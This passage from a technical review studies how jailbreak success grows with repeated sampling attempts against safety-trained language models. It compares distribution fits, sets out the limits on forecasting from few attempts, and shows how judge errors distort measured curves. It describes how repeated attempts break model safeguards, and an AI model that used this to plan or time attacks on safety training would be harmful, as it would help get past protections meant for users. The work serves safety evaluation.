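A Beta distribution cannot produce this continuing rise, because its exponent settles at α once N is well above β. The Granite results do not fit a log-normal exactly either. A log-normal with the fitted mean and standard deviation would have local exponents of about 0.7 at N = 300, 1.0 at 1,000 and 1.2 at 3,000. The measured exponents are lower, so the real tail thins out more slowly than that log-normal, though faster than a power law.

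The experiment tests the shape of the distribution more than forecasting from small samples. The first run collected 30,000 answers per prompt and the second 10,000, whereas SABER's forecasts used 100 attempts per prompt. Biroli's results do not show how well the barrier model would do with so little data.

### Stricter judges and unseen prompts

Biroli had a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, label the same answers. On the 3B model, Granite flagged 4.4% of the answers in the first run, HarmBench flagged 0.3%, and both flagged 0.12%. A stricter judge lowers every measured p and leaves more prompts with no observed failures. When an answer counted as a failure only if both judges flagged it, 39 of the 400 prompts never failed in 10,000 attempts on the 3B model, and 43 never failed on the 7B model. The barrier model still gave the best forecasts.

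| Model | Judge | Barrier model error | Beta error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Both agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

How the fit handled the hardest prompts mattered as much as the choice of distribution family. In an earlier version of the fit, Biroli estimated the parameters prompt by prompt and dropped every prompt with fewer than three failures. When both judges had to agree, that version had errors of 0.17 and 0.22, worse than the Beta distribution's 0.10 and 0.15. On the 3B model, it discarded 98 of the 400 prompts, nearly all from the lower tail. The later version keeps these prompts and uses the probability of seeing so few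 failures, as the Beta-binomial likelihood does.

To test the forecasts on new prompts, Biroli randomly split the 400 prompts in half, fitted the model to one half and predicted the surviving share in the other. Over 20 splits, the average errors under the stricter labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 for the barrier model and from 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta distribution. With Granite's labels on the 3B model, both did badly (0.46 and 0.59), because in a set of only 200 prompts, one or two determine the end of the curve.

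A smaller check used 200 HarmBench prompts on the 3B model, with 50 variations for fitting and 1,950 for testing. With Granite's labels, the errors were 0.11 for the barrier model, 0.19 for the Beta distribution and 0.78 for the power law. Under the two stricter sets of labels, 86 and 135 of the 200 prompts never failed, and every method came within 0.04. The surviving share hardly changed in those cases, so they provide little evidence about which distribution is right.

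The distribution of p in this second set also differed by type of request. Across HarmBench's six request categories, the average of −log p under Granite's labels ranged from 2.6 to 3.8, so the median p of the easiest category was about three times that of the hardest. A test set that combined very different kinds of request could have a lower tail that no single log-normal describes.

All these curves depend on automatic judges that often disagreed with a person. In a blind check of 500 answers from the 3B model, only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. On the 20 hardest prompts, the person agreed with only 2 of the 97 checked flags that Granite alone had raised, so the measured lower tail for those prompts mostly reflects Granite's false alarms.

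The person also found 3 harmful answers among 96 that both judges had passed. Both judges passed 3.8 million of the 4 million answers in the run, so that rate would mean about 119,000 missed harmful answers, roughly four times the number of harmful answers that the check implies among the flagged ones. This estimate is based on only three answers, but even 1%, the low end of the confidence interval, would mean 38,000. The results therefore support a log-normal shape for failures as these judges define them, but the distribution of truly harmful answers could differ.

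The evidence is narrow in other ways. Only two models, from the same family, went through the full test at 10,000 attempts. Nearly all the results come from one set of English prompts, and Biroli tested no large commercial model.

### A Beta distribution with a point mass at zero

Some jailbreak datasets contain many prompts that never fail in testing, and the Beta model needs a different change to fit them. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three open models protected by a published defence, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. Depending on the model, between 33 and 85 of the requests never succeeded. A Beta distribution gives no probability to exactly p = 0, so they added a point mass there and modelled the other requests with a Beta distribution.

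They fitted this zero-inflated Beta by the method of moments, which chooses parameters so that averages such as the mean and variance match the data. The fit failed to reproduce even the attack success rates measured at 100 attempts.

| Model | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

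All three forecasts for 1,000 attempts are below the rates already measured at 100, which is impossible for the same set of requests. Zhang and colleagues rejected the fit and drew no conclusion about budgets above 100 attempts. They attribute the failure to their data having two peaks, since some requests succeed on nearly every attempt and many others succeed rarely.

The fitting method is at least as likely a cause. A Beta distribution can have two peaks, as the one fitted to ADV-LLM does, so two peaks alone do not rule out a Beta. The forecasts also look as if the fit had assigned every request with no success in testing to the point mass. ASR@N could then never exceed the measured 67%, 22% and 15%, and the Beta part would still leave some of the remaining requests unbroken at N = 100.

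A maximum-likelihood fit would have avoided the mismatch. If the best value of the point mass w lies between 0 and 1, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to w is zero there, which makes the model's probability of no failures in testing equal to the observed share of prompts with none. The fitted ASR@100 would then have equalled the measured value. The results of Zhang and colleagues are therefore good evidence against their moment fit but weaker evidence against zero-inflated Beta distributions in general.

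The Gemma data are also too sparse to determine a distribution. The 10,000 attempts produced only 22 successes, spread over 15 requests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a new random seed on different hardware, 8 requests succeeded.

### Which way each wrong choice errs

Suppose a Beta distribution fits the results of a small test. If the true distribution is log-normal, fewer prompts have p near zero than the fit implies. The forecast of ASR@N is then too low at large budgets, and the model looks safer than it is. If some prompts can never fail, the forecast is too high, because under the Beta fit those prompts have a very small p and eventually fail.

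Among the four matched distributions, a Beta forecast can be too low or too high. It gives an ASR@1000 of 87%, but the true value is 99.95% if p is log-normal and 33% if two thirds of the prompts never fail. In the log-normal case, the forecast is only 13 percentage points too low, but it overstates the number of unbroken prompts by a factor of about 270.

| Forecaster assumes | Truth: Beta | Truth: log-normal | Truth: some prompts never fail |
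|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | correct | ASR@N too low | ASR@N too high |
| Log-normal | ASR@N too high | correct | ASR@N too high |
| Some prompts never fail | ASR@N too low | ASR@N too low | correct |

These directions apply at large budgets, but the error can go the other way at smaller ones, as it did at 100 attempts in the earlier example, where half the prompts had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0.001.

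The available jailbreak forecasts more often suggest a thinner tail than the Beta distribution's. Feng and colleagues' SABER forecasts were too low in nine of twelve comparisons, as expected if the local exponent kept rising after the test ended. Neither they nor Kazdan and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution on their data, so their results do not show whether the Beta or the log-normal forecasts better.

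## What a limited number of attempts cannot determine

The four matched distributions in the last section give the same expected results after two attempts per prompt, so a two-attempt test can't distinguish them, even with more prompts. Counts from n attempts per prompt determine only n numbers about the distribution of p, and any forecast beyond n attempts depends on further numbers.

### Counts and moments

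The n numbers are the first n moments of the distribution. The j-th moment, m_j, is the average of p^j over the prompts, so m₁ is the mean failure probability. With two attempts per prompt, the expected shares of prompts with zero, one and two failures are

P(0) = 1 − 2m₁ + m₂, P(1) = 2(m₁ − m₂), P(2) = m₂.

These shares determine m₁ and m₂, and m₁ and m₂ determine the shares. The third moment and all later ones are absent.

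The same holds for any n. The share of prompts with c failures is the average of C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c). This expands into powers of p no higher than p^n, so its average is a combination of the first n moments. Conversely, the counts determine each of these moments, because m_j is the average of C(c, j)/C(n, j), the chance that j attempts picked at random from a prompt's n all failed. Two distributions with the same first n moments therefore produce the same distribution of counts, however many prompts the testers use. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, credit this result to a 1963 paper by Teicher.

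The surviving share also depends on moments:

S(N) = 1 − N·m₁ + C(N, 2)·m₂ − … ± m_N.

The counts supply every term in the formula for S(N) up to N = n, but at N = n + 1 the formula also includes a moment that the test does not measure. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that for every N above n, there are two distributions that give identical counts but different values of S(N).

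### The range after two attempts

With a mean of 0.1 and a second moment of 0.03, the values used in the last section, the surviving share after three attempts is S(3) = 0.79 − m₃, where m₃ is the third moment. Given the first two moments, m₃ can be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.0246, so S(3) lies between 76.5% and 78.1%. This range is narrow but widens quickly as the number of attempts, N, grows.

At one extreme, a third of the prompts fail with probability 0.3 and the rest never fail. At the other, 2.4% of the prompts always fail and the rest fail with probability 0.078.

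| Attempts (N) | S(N), p = 0 or 0.3 | S(N), p = 0.078 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | practically 0% |

The Beta distribution with the same two moments gives 28.5% at N = 100. m₁ and m₂ determine its two parameters, and the Beta formula then determines all the higher moments, including m₃ = 0.0128, so a Beta forecast is precise because of that formula and not because of the counts.

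No distribution with these two moments can have an S(N) outside the limits in the table. For any N above 2, there is a quadratic in p that equals (1 − p)^N at p = 0 and is tangent to it at p = 0.3. The third derivative of (1 − p)^N is negative for p below 1, so this quadratic never drops below the curve between 0 and 1, and its average is at least S(N). That average depends only on m₁ and m₂, so it is an upper limit for every distribution with those moments. The mixture of 0 and 0.3 reaches this limit because the quadratic equals the curve at both values. A quadratic that is tangent to the curve at p = 0.078 and meets it at p = 1 gives the lower limit in the same way.

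For larger even n, Singh and Singh calculate the limits from similar mixtures. The highest S(N) comes from a mixture of zero and n/2 other values, and the lowest from a mixture of one and n/2 other values.

In exceptional cases, only one distribution is consistent with the counts. For example, if the second moment equals the square of the mean, every prompt must have the same p, and two attempts per prompt determine the whole curve. A test with a finite number of prompts could not confirm this exact equality.

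### More attempts or more prompts

Each further attempt per prompt adds another known moment of the distribution of p and narrows the range. The next table shows how much the range narrows when p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15. In this example, the testers have unlimited prompts, so they know the expected counts exactly, but they do not know that the distribution is a Beta.

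| Attempts in testing (n) | Possible S(100) | Possible S(10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% to 66.7% | 0% to 66.7% |
| 4 | 2.4% to 52.3% | 0% to 52.3% |
| 10 | 21.3% to 34.3% | 0% to 34.0% |
| 100 | 28.5% exactly | 2.9% to 8.1% |

The true values are 28.5% and 5.7%. Ten attempts per prompt give a useful range for S(100) but almost no lower limit for S(10,000). After 100 attempts, the testers still could not rule out that about 8% of the prompts never fail, although every prompt in this distribution eventually fails.

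Testing more prompts only reduces the random error in the counts. Singh and Singh illustrate this with a test of 64 attempts per prompt. If the per-prompt failure probability p is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected share of prompts with no failure in N attempts, S(N), is 1/(N + 1), or about one in 10,000 at N = 10,000. A discrete mixture of 33 values of p has the same first 64 moments, so it produces the same distribution of counts. But its smallest value is about 0.0013, so its S(N) at N = 10,000 is only about one in a hundred million.

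With a realistic number of prompts, the uncertainty is larger than in these tables. Singh and Singh derive a simple interval that needs only the share of prompts with no failures in testing. A prompt survives N attempts with the probability of surviving n attempts raised to the power N/n. By Jensen's inequality,

S(n)^(N/n) ≤ S(N) ≤ S(n).

Singh and Singh put a 95% confidence interval for S(n) into this formula and simulated tests on MATH problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The typical interval for S(1000) ran from almost zero to 41.7%, while the true value was 6.7%. A method that used all the counts would do better, but they did not develop one for finite samples.

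Testers can reach a larger n with the same total number of attempts if they stop testing each prompt after its first failure. The shares of prompts that survive 1, 2, …, n attempts determine the first n moments, just as complete counts do. In the Beta example, measuring S(100) this way takes an average of 41 attempts per prompt instead of 100. The moment estimates are noisier than those from complete counts, and the judge has to be reliable because one false alarm ends testing on a prompt.

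### Ranges for real problems

Singh and Singh calculated the same kind of range for mathematics and programming problems, using the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues published. They treated each problem's observed success rate as its true p. They then calculated the counts that 16 or 64 attempts per problem would give on infinitely many such problems, and the values of S(1000) compatible with those counts.

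| Problems and model | S(1000) | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The 64-attempt ranges are surprisingly narrow for a forecast at 1,000 attempts. On GSM8K, only one of the 127 problems has a success probability below 0.2, at 0.0013. After 64 attempts, the success counts for the easy problems hardly overlap with those for the hard one.

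Singh and Singh found that the number of problems with p between 1/N and 1/n is a poor guide to the width of the range, even though these problems affect S(N) strongly and rarely produce a success in n attempts. They built artificial sets with the same nine hard problems and changed only the success probabilities of the other 119. With 64 attempts, the width of the range varied from about one part in 10,000 of the surviving share to less than one part in 10^19. The same moments have to fit both the easy and the hard problems, so a simple arrangement of the easy ones leaves less uncertainty about the hard ones.

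A test on a few hundred prompts cannot achieve the narrow ranges in the table, because those ranges require almost perfect knowledge of the moments. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) notes that recovering a distribution with an error of order 1/k from its first k moments requires estimates of those moments accurate to roughly 1/2^k. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so this accuracy takes about 4^k prompts, or about four billion for 16 moments. The paper uses combinations of the moments, called Chebyshev moments, that tolerate much larger errors but add no information about moments above n.

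Singh and Singh also fitted a Beta distribution to the 64-attempt counts, after a small adjustment that gave unsolved problems a success probability slightly above zero. On MATH, the fitted distribution predicted that 8.7% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts for the 8B model and 4.3% for the 70B model, compared with reference values of 6.6% and 3.0%. On GSM8K, it predicted 0.001%, while the reference value was 0.21%, about 200 times higher. The single hard problem accounts for that whole discrepancy, which is only about 0.2 percentage points. In a safety test, however, testers may need to find the one prompt that behaves unlike the rest.

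### A small group with a heavier tail

A straight-line forecast can miss a slowly shrinking component, as Kazdan and colleagues warned. Whether testers could notice the component in time depends on its size. Suppose that

S(N) = 0.95·N^(−0.8) + 0.05·N^(−0.1).

This is roughly the curve for a set in which 95% of the prompts have a tail exponent of 0.8 and 5% have an exponent of 0.1. The last column shows values extrapolated along a straight line on log-log axes through the values at 10 and 100 attempts.

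| Attempts (N) | Large group | Small group | S(N) | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1% | 4.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

At 10,000 attempts, the line predicts less than a quarter of the true number of survivors. It therefore overstates the attack success rate, whereas fitting a Beta distribution to log-normal data understates it.

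A careful tester would take the drop in the local exponent, from 0.65 at 10 attempts to 0.40 at 100, as a warning. If the small group makes up only 0.5% of the prompts, the exponent drops from 0.78 to 0.72, a change that sampling error would easily hide. The line still underpredicts the survivors by a factor of three at 10,000 attempts and about 50 at a million. A set of 159 prompts would typically include one prompt from such a group or none, so the testers might never sample it.

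### Estimating the distribution without a family

Statisticians have studied how well one can recover the distribution of p without assuming a Beta or any other family. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) compare the problem to tossing many coins with different biases, each only a few times. Their method considers all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 and chooses one that makes the observed counts most probable. The Beta-binomial method uses the same likelihood but considers only Beta distributions.

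They measure error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which one would have to shift p to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With M prompts and n attempts on each, the error rates are:

| Method | Number of attempts | Error of order |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates c/n, with many prompts | any n much smaller than M | 1/√n |
| Maximum likelihood | up to about log M | 1/n |
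| Maximum likelihood | from about log M to nearly M^(2/9) | 1/√(n·log M) |

Musco and colleagues extended the upper limit in the last row to nearly M^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a test with 100 attempts per prompt would need about a billion prompts to meet the original limit and 100 million to meet the new one. Jailbreak tests with 100 or 400 prompts are therefore far too small for the guarantees to apply, although the method itself still works on such data.

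No other method can make the worst-case error shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of attempts per prompt. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) uses a pair of distributions that have the same first n moments but lie more than 1/(2n) apart. Both produce the same distribution of failure counts, so any estimate must be wrong by at least half that distance for one of them. This puts the worst-case error above 1/(4n), even with unlimited prompts.

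An error of that size would be harmless in most applications, but it is large in the lower tail. With n = 100, the error is 0.0025, and shifting every prompt from p = 0.0025 to p = 0 would move the distribution by only that much while raising S(10,000) from practically zero to 100%. In general, the slope of (1 − p)^N never exceeds N in size, so an error of 1/(4n) in the distribution can change S(N) by up to N/(4n). Once N reaches 4n, that limit is 100 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't restrict the forecast at all.

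The best-fitting distribution may not be unique either. Vinayak and colleagues note that the maximum-likelihood fit gives a single best set of expected counts, but that many distributions can produce those counts. These distributions can differ in their higher moments, so a forecast beyond n attempts depends on which one the fitting program happens to return.

Testers can solve the problem by assuming that the failure probabilities follow a discrete mixture with a small enough number of values. According to Ye and Bickel, n attempts per prompt can identify a mixture of K values when n is at least 2K − 1. A mixture of two values has three unknowns (the values and the share of prompts at one of them), so it needs three attempts per prompt. With 100 attempts per prompt, testers could in principle identify up to 50 values, but they would first have to know that there are no more than 50, which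 they cannot learn from the counts.

### Animals that no one has caught

Ecologists met the same difficulty when counting wild animals. In a capture-recapture study, they set traps on T occasions, marking and releasing each animal they catch. They then estimate how many animals they never caught from the numbers caught once, twice and so on. Some animals are harder to trap than others, so each has its own capture probability p, and its probability of avoiding capture on all T occasions is (1 − p)^T.

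*Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict almost the same captures from populations of very different sizes. Even very large samples would not reveal which model was right. A follow-up, *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), gave worked examples, including one that compares a logit-normal distribution with the Beta distribution (α = 0.25, β = 1.13) that best matches it over five trapping occasions.

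| Times caught | Share of caught animals, logit-normal | Share of caught animals, Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

For every 100 animals caught, the logit-normal model implies 83 uncaught animals, and the Beta model implies 156. In another example, with six occasions, a uniform distribution and a discrete mixture of three values give exactly the same shares but imply 22 and 15 uncaught animals, respectively. Every animal in that example has at least a 5% chance of capture at some point, so the difference does not depend on uncatchable animals.

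*Mixture models for estimating the size of a closed population* (2003) fitted Beta, logit-normal and discrete models to real data on snowshoe hare captures and bird species counts, and the estimated totals again depended on the model. *The Use of Mixed Logit Models to Reflect Heterogeneity in Capture-Recapture Studies* (Coull and Agresti, 1999) found that when capture probabilities are small or very unequal, the likelihood is nearly flat, so very different population sizes fit the data almost equally well.

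Unlike ecologists who estimate the size of a population from captured animals, safety testers know how many prompts they tested and can count those with no failures. In Link's comparison, 45% of the animals escape capture under the logit-normal model and 61% under the Beta, a difference that testers would see at once. Testers are instead uncertain about what would happen from attempt n + 1 onward. Surveys of sites for a species are a closer parallel, since surveyors know how many sites had no sightings but not which of those the species occupies. Royle (2006) found that models of such surveys can also fit the data equally well but disagree about the number of occupied sites.

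### What a named family adds

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the problem disappears within the families that ecologists commonly use. If the distribution is a Beta, three trapping occasions are enough to determine it, and a discrete mixture of K values needs 2K occasions. (Safety testers need one attempt fewer in each case because they also observe the prompts with zero failures.) Holzmann and colleagues agree with Link if the analyst assumes nothing about the distribution. Link's objection is that ecologists rarely have grounds for preferring one family to another, so proving that each family gives a unique answer does little to establish which answer is right.

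The case for ruling out the extreme mixtures is stronger. A real set of varied prompts is unlikely to have only two failure probabilities, and Biroli's measurements in *Escaping Alignment* show a broad spread. Assuming a smooth distribution therefore removes the most extreme forecasts. In the example with two attempts per prompt, the possible values of S(100) range from 0.03% to 66.7%, but the log-normal distribution gives 6.2% and the Beta gives 28.5%.

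Smoothness alone does not determine the tail, though. The density

0.2 + 9.6p − 24p² + 16p³

is smooth and has the same first two moments as the uniform distribution. Its height at p = 0 is 0.2 instead of 1, so at large budgets it leaves only a fifth as many survivors. Singh and Singh also construct pairs of smooth densities with identical counts and different tail exponents. As n grows, the differences between such pairs must oscillate more and more rapidly, which makes them less plausible as descriptions of real prompts. More attempts thus strengthen the case for relying on smoothness, at least for budgets not far beyond n.

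A parametric forecast can still be useful under these conditions. Singh and Singh allow Beta or power-law forecasts but ask testers to report them separately from direct measurements, state the model, and check it against budgets left out of the fit. Passing this check supports the model only over the budgets tested. For instance, SABER's forecasts from 100 to 1,000 attempts provide evidence about a tenfold extrapolation but little evidence about a thousandfold one.

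Fitting different distribution families shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of family. A tester with exact two-attempt results could report S(2) as a measurement and give both the Beta and the log-normal forecasts of S(100), labeled as such. The gap between the forecasts gives the reader more information than either forecast alone, but it is not a confidence interval, since both families could be wrong.

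## Why measured curves turn exponential at large budgets

Some measured jailbreak curves fall slowly at first, roughly like a power law, and then drop exponentially. A strong attack could cause this by giving every prompt some minimum chance of failing. A test set with too few prompts to include very hard ones would have the same effect, and so would a judge that occasionally flags safe answers.

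The cause matters for safety. If there is a true minimum failure probability, every prompt will fail after enough attempts. If the test set is too small, prompts outside it may take far more attempts to fail than the curve implies. If the judge raises false alarms, some of the prompts counted as failures may never have produced a harmful answer.

### A minimum failure probability under strong attacks

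Halder and colleagues measured how attack success grows with the number of attempts, both with and without an attack. They tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including chat versions of Llama and OLMo, on harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. For the attacks they used two published methods, and the open model Mistral-7B judged the answers. They fitted each curve with

log(−log ASR@N) = log C − ν·log N − μN.

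With μ = 0, this is a power law, and a positive μ adds the exponential factor. A power law fitted the data without an attack, but the curves under attack generally needed the exponential factor. Halder and colleagues report the same main trends for both attack methods and both sets of requests.

Since μ reflects the smallest failure probability among the prompts, they conclude that under a strong attack even the safest prompts keep "some irreducible unsafe mass". With such a minimum, no prompts have p close to zero, and Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a lasting power law requires such prompts.

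Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent well away from a straight line, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed nearly straight. Halder and colleagues attribute this difference to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training.

A straight line shows only that any minimum p is small compared with 1/N, where N is the largest number of attempts tested. A minimum p of 0.00001 would lower the surviving share by 1% at 1,000 attempts and by 63% at 100,000. The stronger model might therefore have a lower minimum rather than none.

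Halder and colleagues also show how a minimum could arise, using a model from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and an attack acts as a magnetic field that pulls sampling towards the unsafe clusters. When the field is weak, some prompts still have almost no chance of an unsafe answer, which gives a power law. A strong field gives every prompt some chance of an unsafe answer, which produces an exponential. The model has only two possible tokens and is much simpler than a real language model, so it makes a minimum plausible but does not show that one caused the measured curves.

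### The hardest prompt in a finite set

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli argues that the exponential part can come from the size of the test set. For a set of K prompts, the surviving share is a sum of K exponentials divided by K:

S(N) = [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_K)^N] / K.

Suppose the smallest failure probability, p₁, is above zero. The term for the prompt with this probability shrinks most slowly, so it starts to dominate once N passes about 1/p₁. From then on, S(N) approaches (1 − p₁)^N / K.

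This is a special case of the formula that Halder and colleagues fitted, with ν = 0, C = 1/K and μ close to p₁, so a good fit to their formula is not evidence against Biroli's explanation. The contrast between curves with and without an attack is not evidence against it either. If an attack raises the hardest prompt's p from one in a million to one in a thousand, the exponential part begins after about 1,000 attempts instead of a million. The exponential part would also begin earlier for a weaker model than for a stronger one.

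The clearest example is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Granite's labels. Granite flagged at least 90 of the 10,000 answers to each of the 400 prompts, so the smallest measured p, p₁, was 0.009 and 1/p₁ was 111. The curve followed the fitted barrier model up to a budget of about 111 attempts and then diverged from it. Its local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100, close to N·p₁, which is 90 at 10,000 attempts.

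The barrier model also predicts roughly where the break occurs. With the fitted median and spread, about one prompt in 400 should have p below 0.010, and the smallest measured p was 0.009.

To test the explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the prompts, 300 for each subset size, and plotted the median surviving share. Each subset followed the barrier model's curve until its hardest prompt dominated the surviving share, and the break moved to larger N as the subsets grew. If all prompts shared a minimum failure probability, adding prompts could not move the break much beyond 1 divided by that minimum. But the test can't rule out a minimum well below 0.9%, because none of the 400 prompts had a measured p that low.

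The median is the right choice for this test because the mean doesn't depend on subset size. Every prompt appears in the same number of subsets of a given size, so the surviving share averaged over those subsets equals that of the full set. At large N, the few subsets that contain the hardest prompts keep this average up. Most small subsets miss those prompts, so a typical small subset's curve turns exponential at a smaller N than the full set's.

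How early a benchmark's measured curve turns exponential depends strongly on the lower tail. The next table compares the Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15 to the log-normal with the same mean and second moment. For each set size, it gives the value of p below which one prompt is expected to lie, and the budget 1/p at which that prompt begins to dominate the curve.

| Prompts | Smallest p, Beta | Takeover budget, Beta | Smallest p, log-normal | Takeover budget, log-normal |
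|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00009 | 11,000 | 1.2% | 90 |
| 159 | 1.3 × 10^(−7) | 7.7 million | 0.42% | 240 |
| 1,590 | 1.8 × 10^(−10) | 5.5 billion | 0.20% | 510 |
| 15,900 | 2.5 × 10^(−13) | 4 trillion | 0.10% | 970 |

With 159 prompts drawn from the Beta distribution, the curve would almost never reach its exponential part within 10,000 attempts per prompt, whereas with the same number drawn from the log-normal, it would begin to turn exponential after a few hundred. An early turn to exponential on a small benchmark is therefore a sign of a thin lower tail, even if the distribution has no minimum.

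The hardest prompt comes to dominate the surviving share gradually. In the log-normal example, the second-hardest of the 159 prompts has p near 0.55%. It contributes about 73% as much to the surviving share as the hardest prompt at 240 attempts, but only 7% as much at 2,000. By 10,000 attempts, the local exponent would be about 42 for this set, compared with 4.5 for the log-normal distribution itself. A forecaster who applied the set's exponential curve to new prompts would therefore greatly underestimate how many survive.

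When the HarmBench classifier labeled the same answers, Biroli found that the hardest prompts did not come to dominate the curve within 10,000 attempts. The fitted barrier model predicted this transition at about 20,000. Changing only the judge therefore moved the transition from about 100 attempts to more than 10,000.

### How false alarms create a minimum

Suppose that a judge wrongly flags a share ε of safe answers and misses a share m of harmful ones, with the same rates on every prompt. An attempt on a prompt with failure probability p is then flagged with probability p(1 − m) + (1 − p)ε. The chance that the judge does not flag it is

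(1 − ε)(1 − κp), where κ = (1 − m − ε)/(1 − ε).

Raising this to the power N and averaging over the prompts gives

measured S(N) = (1 − ε)^N × average of (1 − κp)^N.

False alarms produce the first factor, which is nearly e^(−εN) when ε is small. A true minimum failure probability of ε would produce an exponential factor of the same form. Missed failures affect only κ, which scales every p equally. If the true curve is a power law, the average is κ^(−α) times S(N) at large budgets, and the exponent α does not change.

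The next table applies each error separately to the Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15. The last column is for prompts that never produce a harmful answer.

| Attempts (N) | True S(N) | Measured S(N), half of failures missed | Measured S(N), 0.1% false alarms | Never-failing prompts counted as failed, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.5% | 36.0% | 25.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 12.8% | 16.3% | 4.7% | 63% |
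| 10,000 | 5.7% | 7.3% | 0.0003% | 99.995% |

Missing half of the failures makes the surviving share about 1.27 times too high, and that ratio stays constant at large N, whereas the error from false alarms grows with the budget. The curve with a 0.1% false-alarm rate is identical to the earlier example with a true minimum p of 0.001, so no analysis of the curve alone could tell them apart.

The false-alarm rate must therefore be far below 1/N. To keep the share of prompts wrongly counted as failures below 10% at 10,000 attempts, a judge can flag at most about one safe answer in 100,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 answers known to be safe, with no false alarms.

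### False alarms in practice

Of Biroli's two judges, Granite mainly raised false alarms on the 3B model, while HarmBench mainly missed harmful answers. Granite flagged 4.4% of answers and HarmBench 0.3%, but the human audit upheld only 14% of Granite's flags, compared with 79% of HarmBench's. Of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught an estimated 85% and HarmBench 30%.

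If HarmBench missed 70% of failures equally on every prompt, an attacker would appear to need about 3.3 times as many attempts, but the shape of the lower tail would not change. The measured distributions differ by more than such a shift. The median p is about 32 times lower under HarmBench's labels than under Granite's, and one standard deviation changes p by a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.7. Granite's false alarms could explain part of this difference, because they raise the smallest measured probabilities by the largest factor, which narrows the distribution.

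Granite's false alarms were not uniform, however. The audit implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.7% of all answers. When Biroli added a constant false-alarm rate to the barrier model, the best-fitting rate was only about 0.3% for the 3B model and 0.01% for the 7B model. A constant rate of 0.3% would put the break near 330 attempts, later than the observed 111, so it can't explain the break on its own.

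The rate was higher on the 20 hardest prompts, where Granite alone flagged 2,893 of 200,000 answers, or about 1.4%. The audit upheld only about 2% of these flags, which implies that about 0.03% of the answers were harmful. The break at N = 111 therefore probably occurs because the hardest prompt in a finite set comes to dominate the curve, and that prompt's measured p is mostly Granite's false-alarm rate on it.

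Some of these false alarms may come from unusual states of the model. In a separate experiment on 30 prompts, about 1% of the random variations pushed the model's internal activations to more than 20 times their normal size. Granite flagged 65% of the answers to these variations, while HarmBench flagged 0.4%. If nearly all of Granite's flags were wrong, they would add about 0.65 percentage points to the measured p, enough to hide a true value of 0.03%.

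Other studies have found that judge errors have a larger effect when testers sample many answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack. With one answer per request, two of their scoring methods gave an attack success rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, keyword matching gave 100% and a judge based on the Qwen3 language model gave 50%. Nguyen and colleagues note that some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Keyword matching can easily count these as failures, because it counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase. They did not check the labels for this experiment by hand, so the true rate could differ from both figures.

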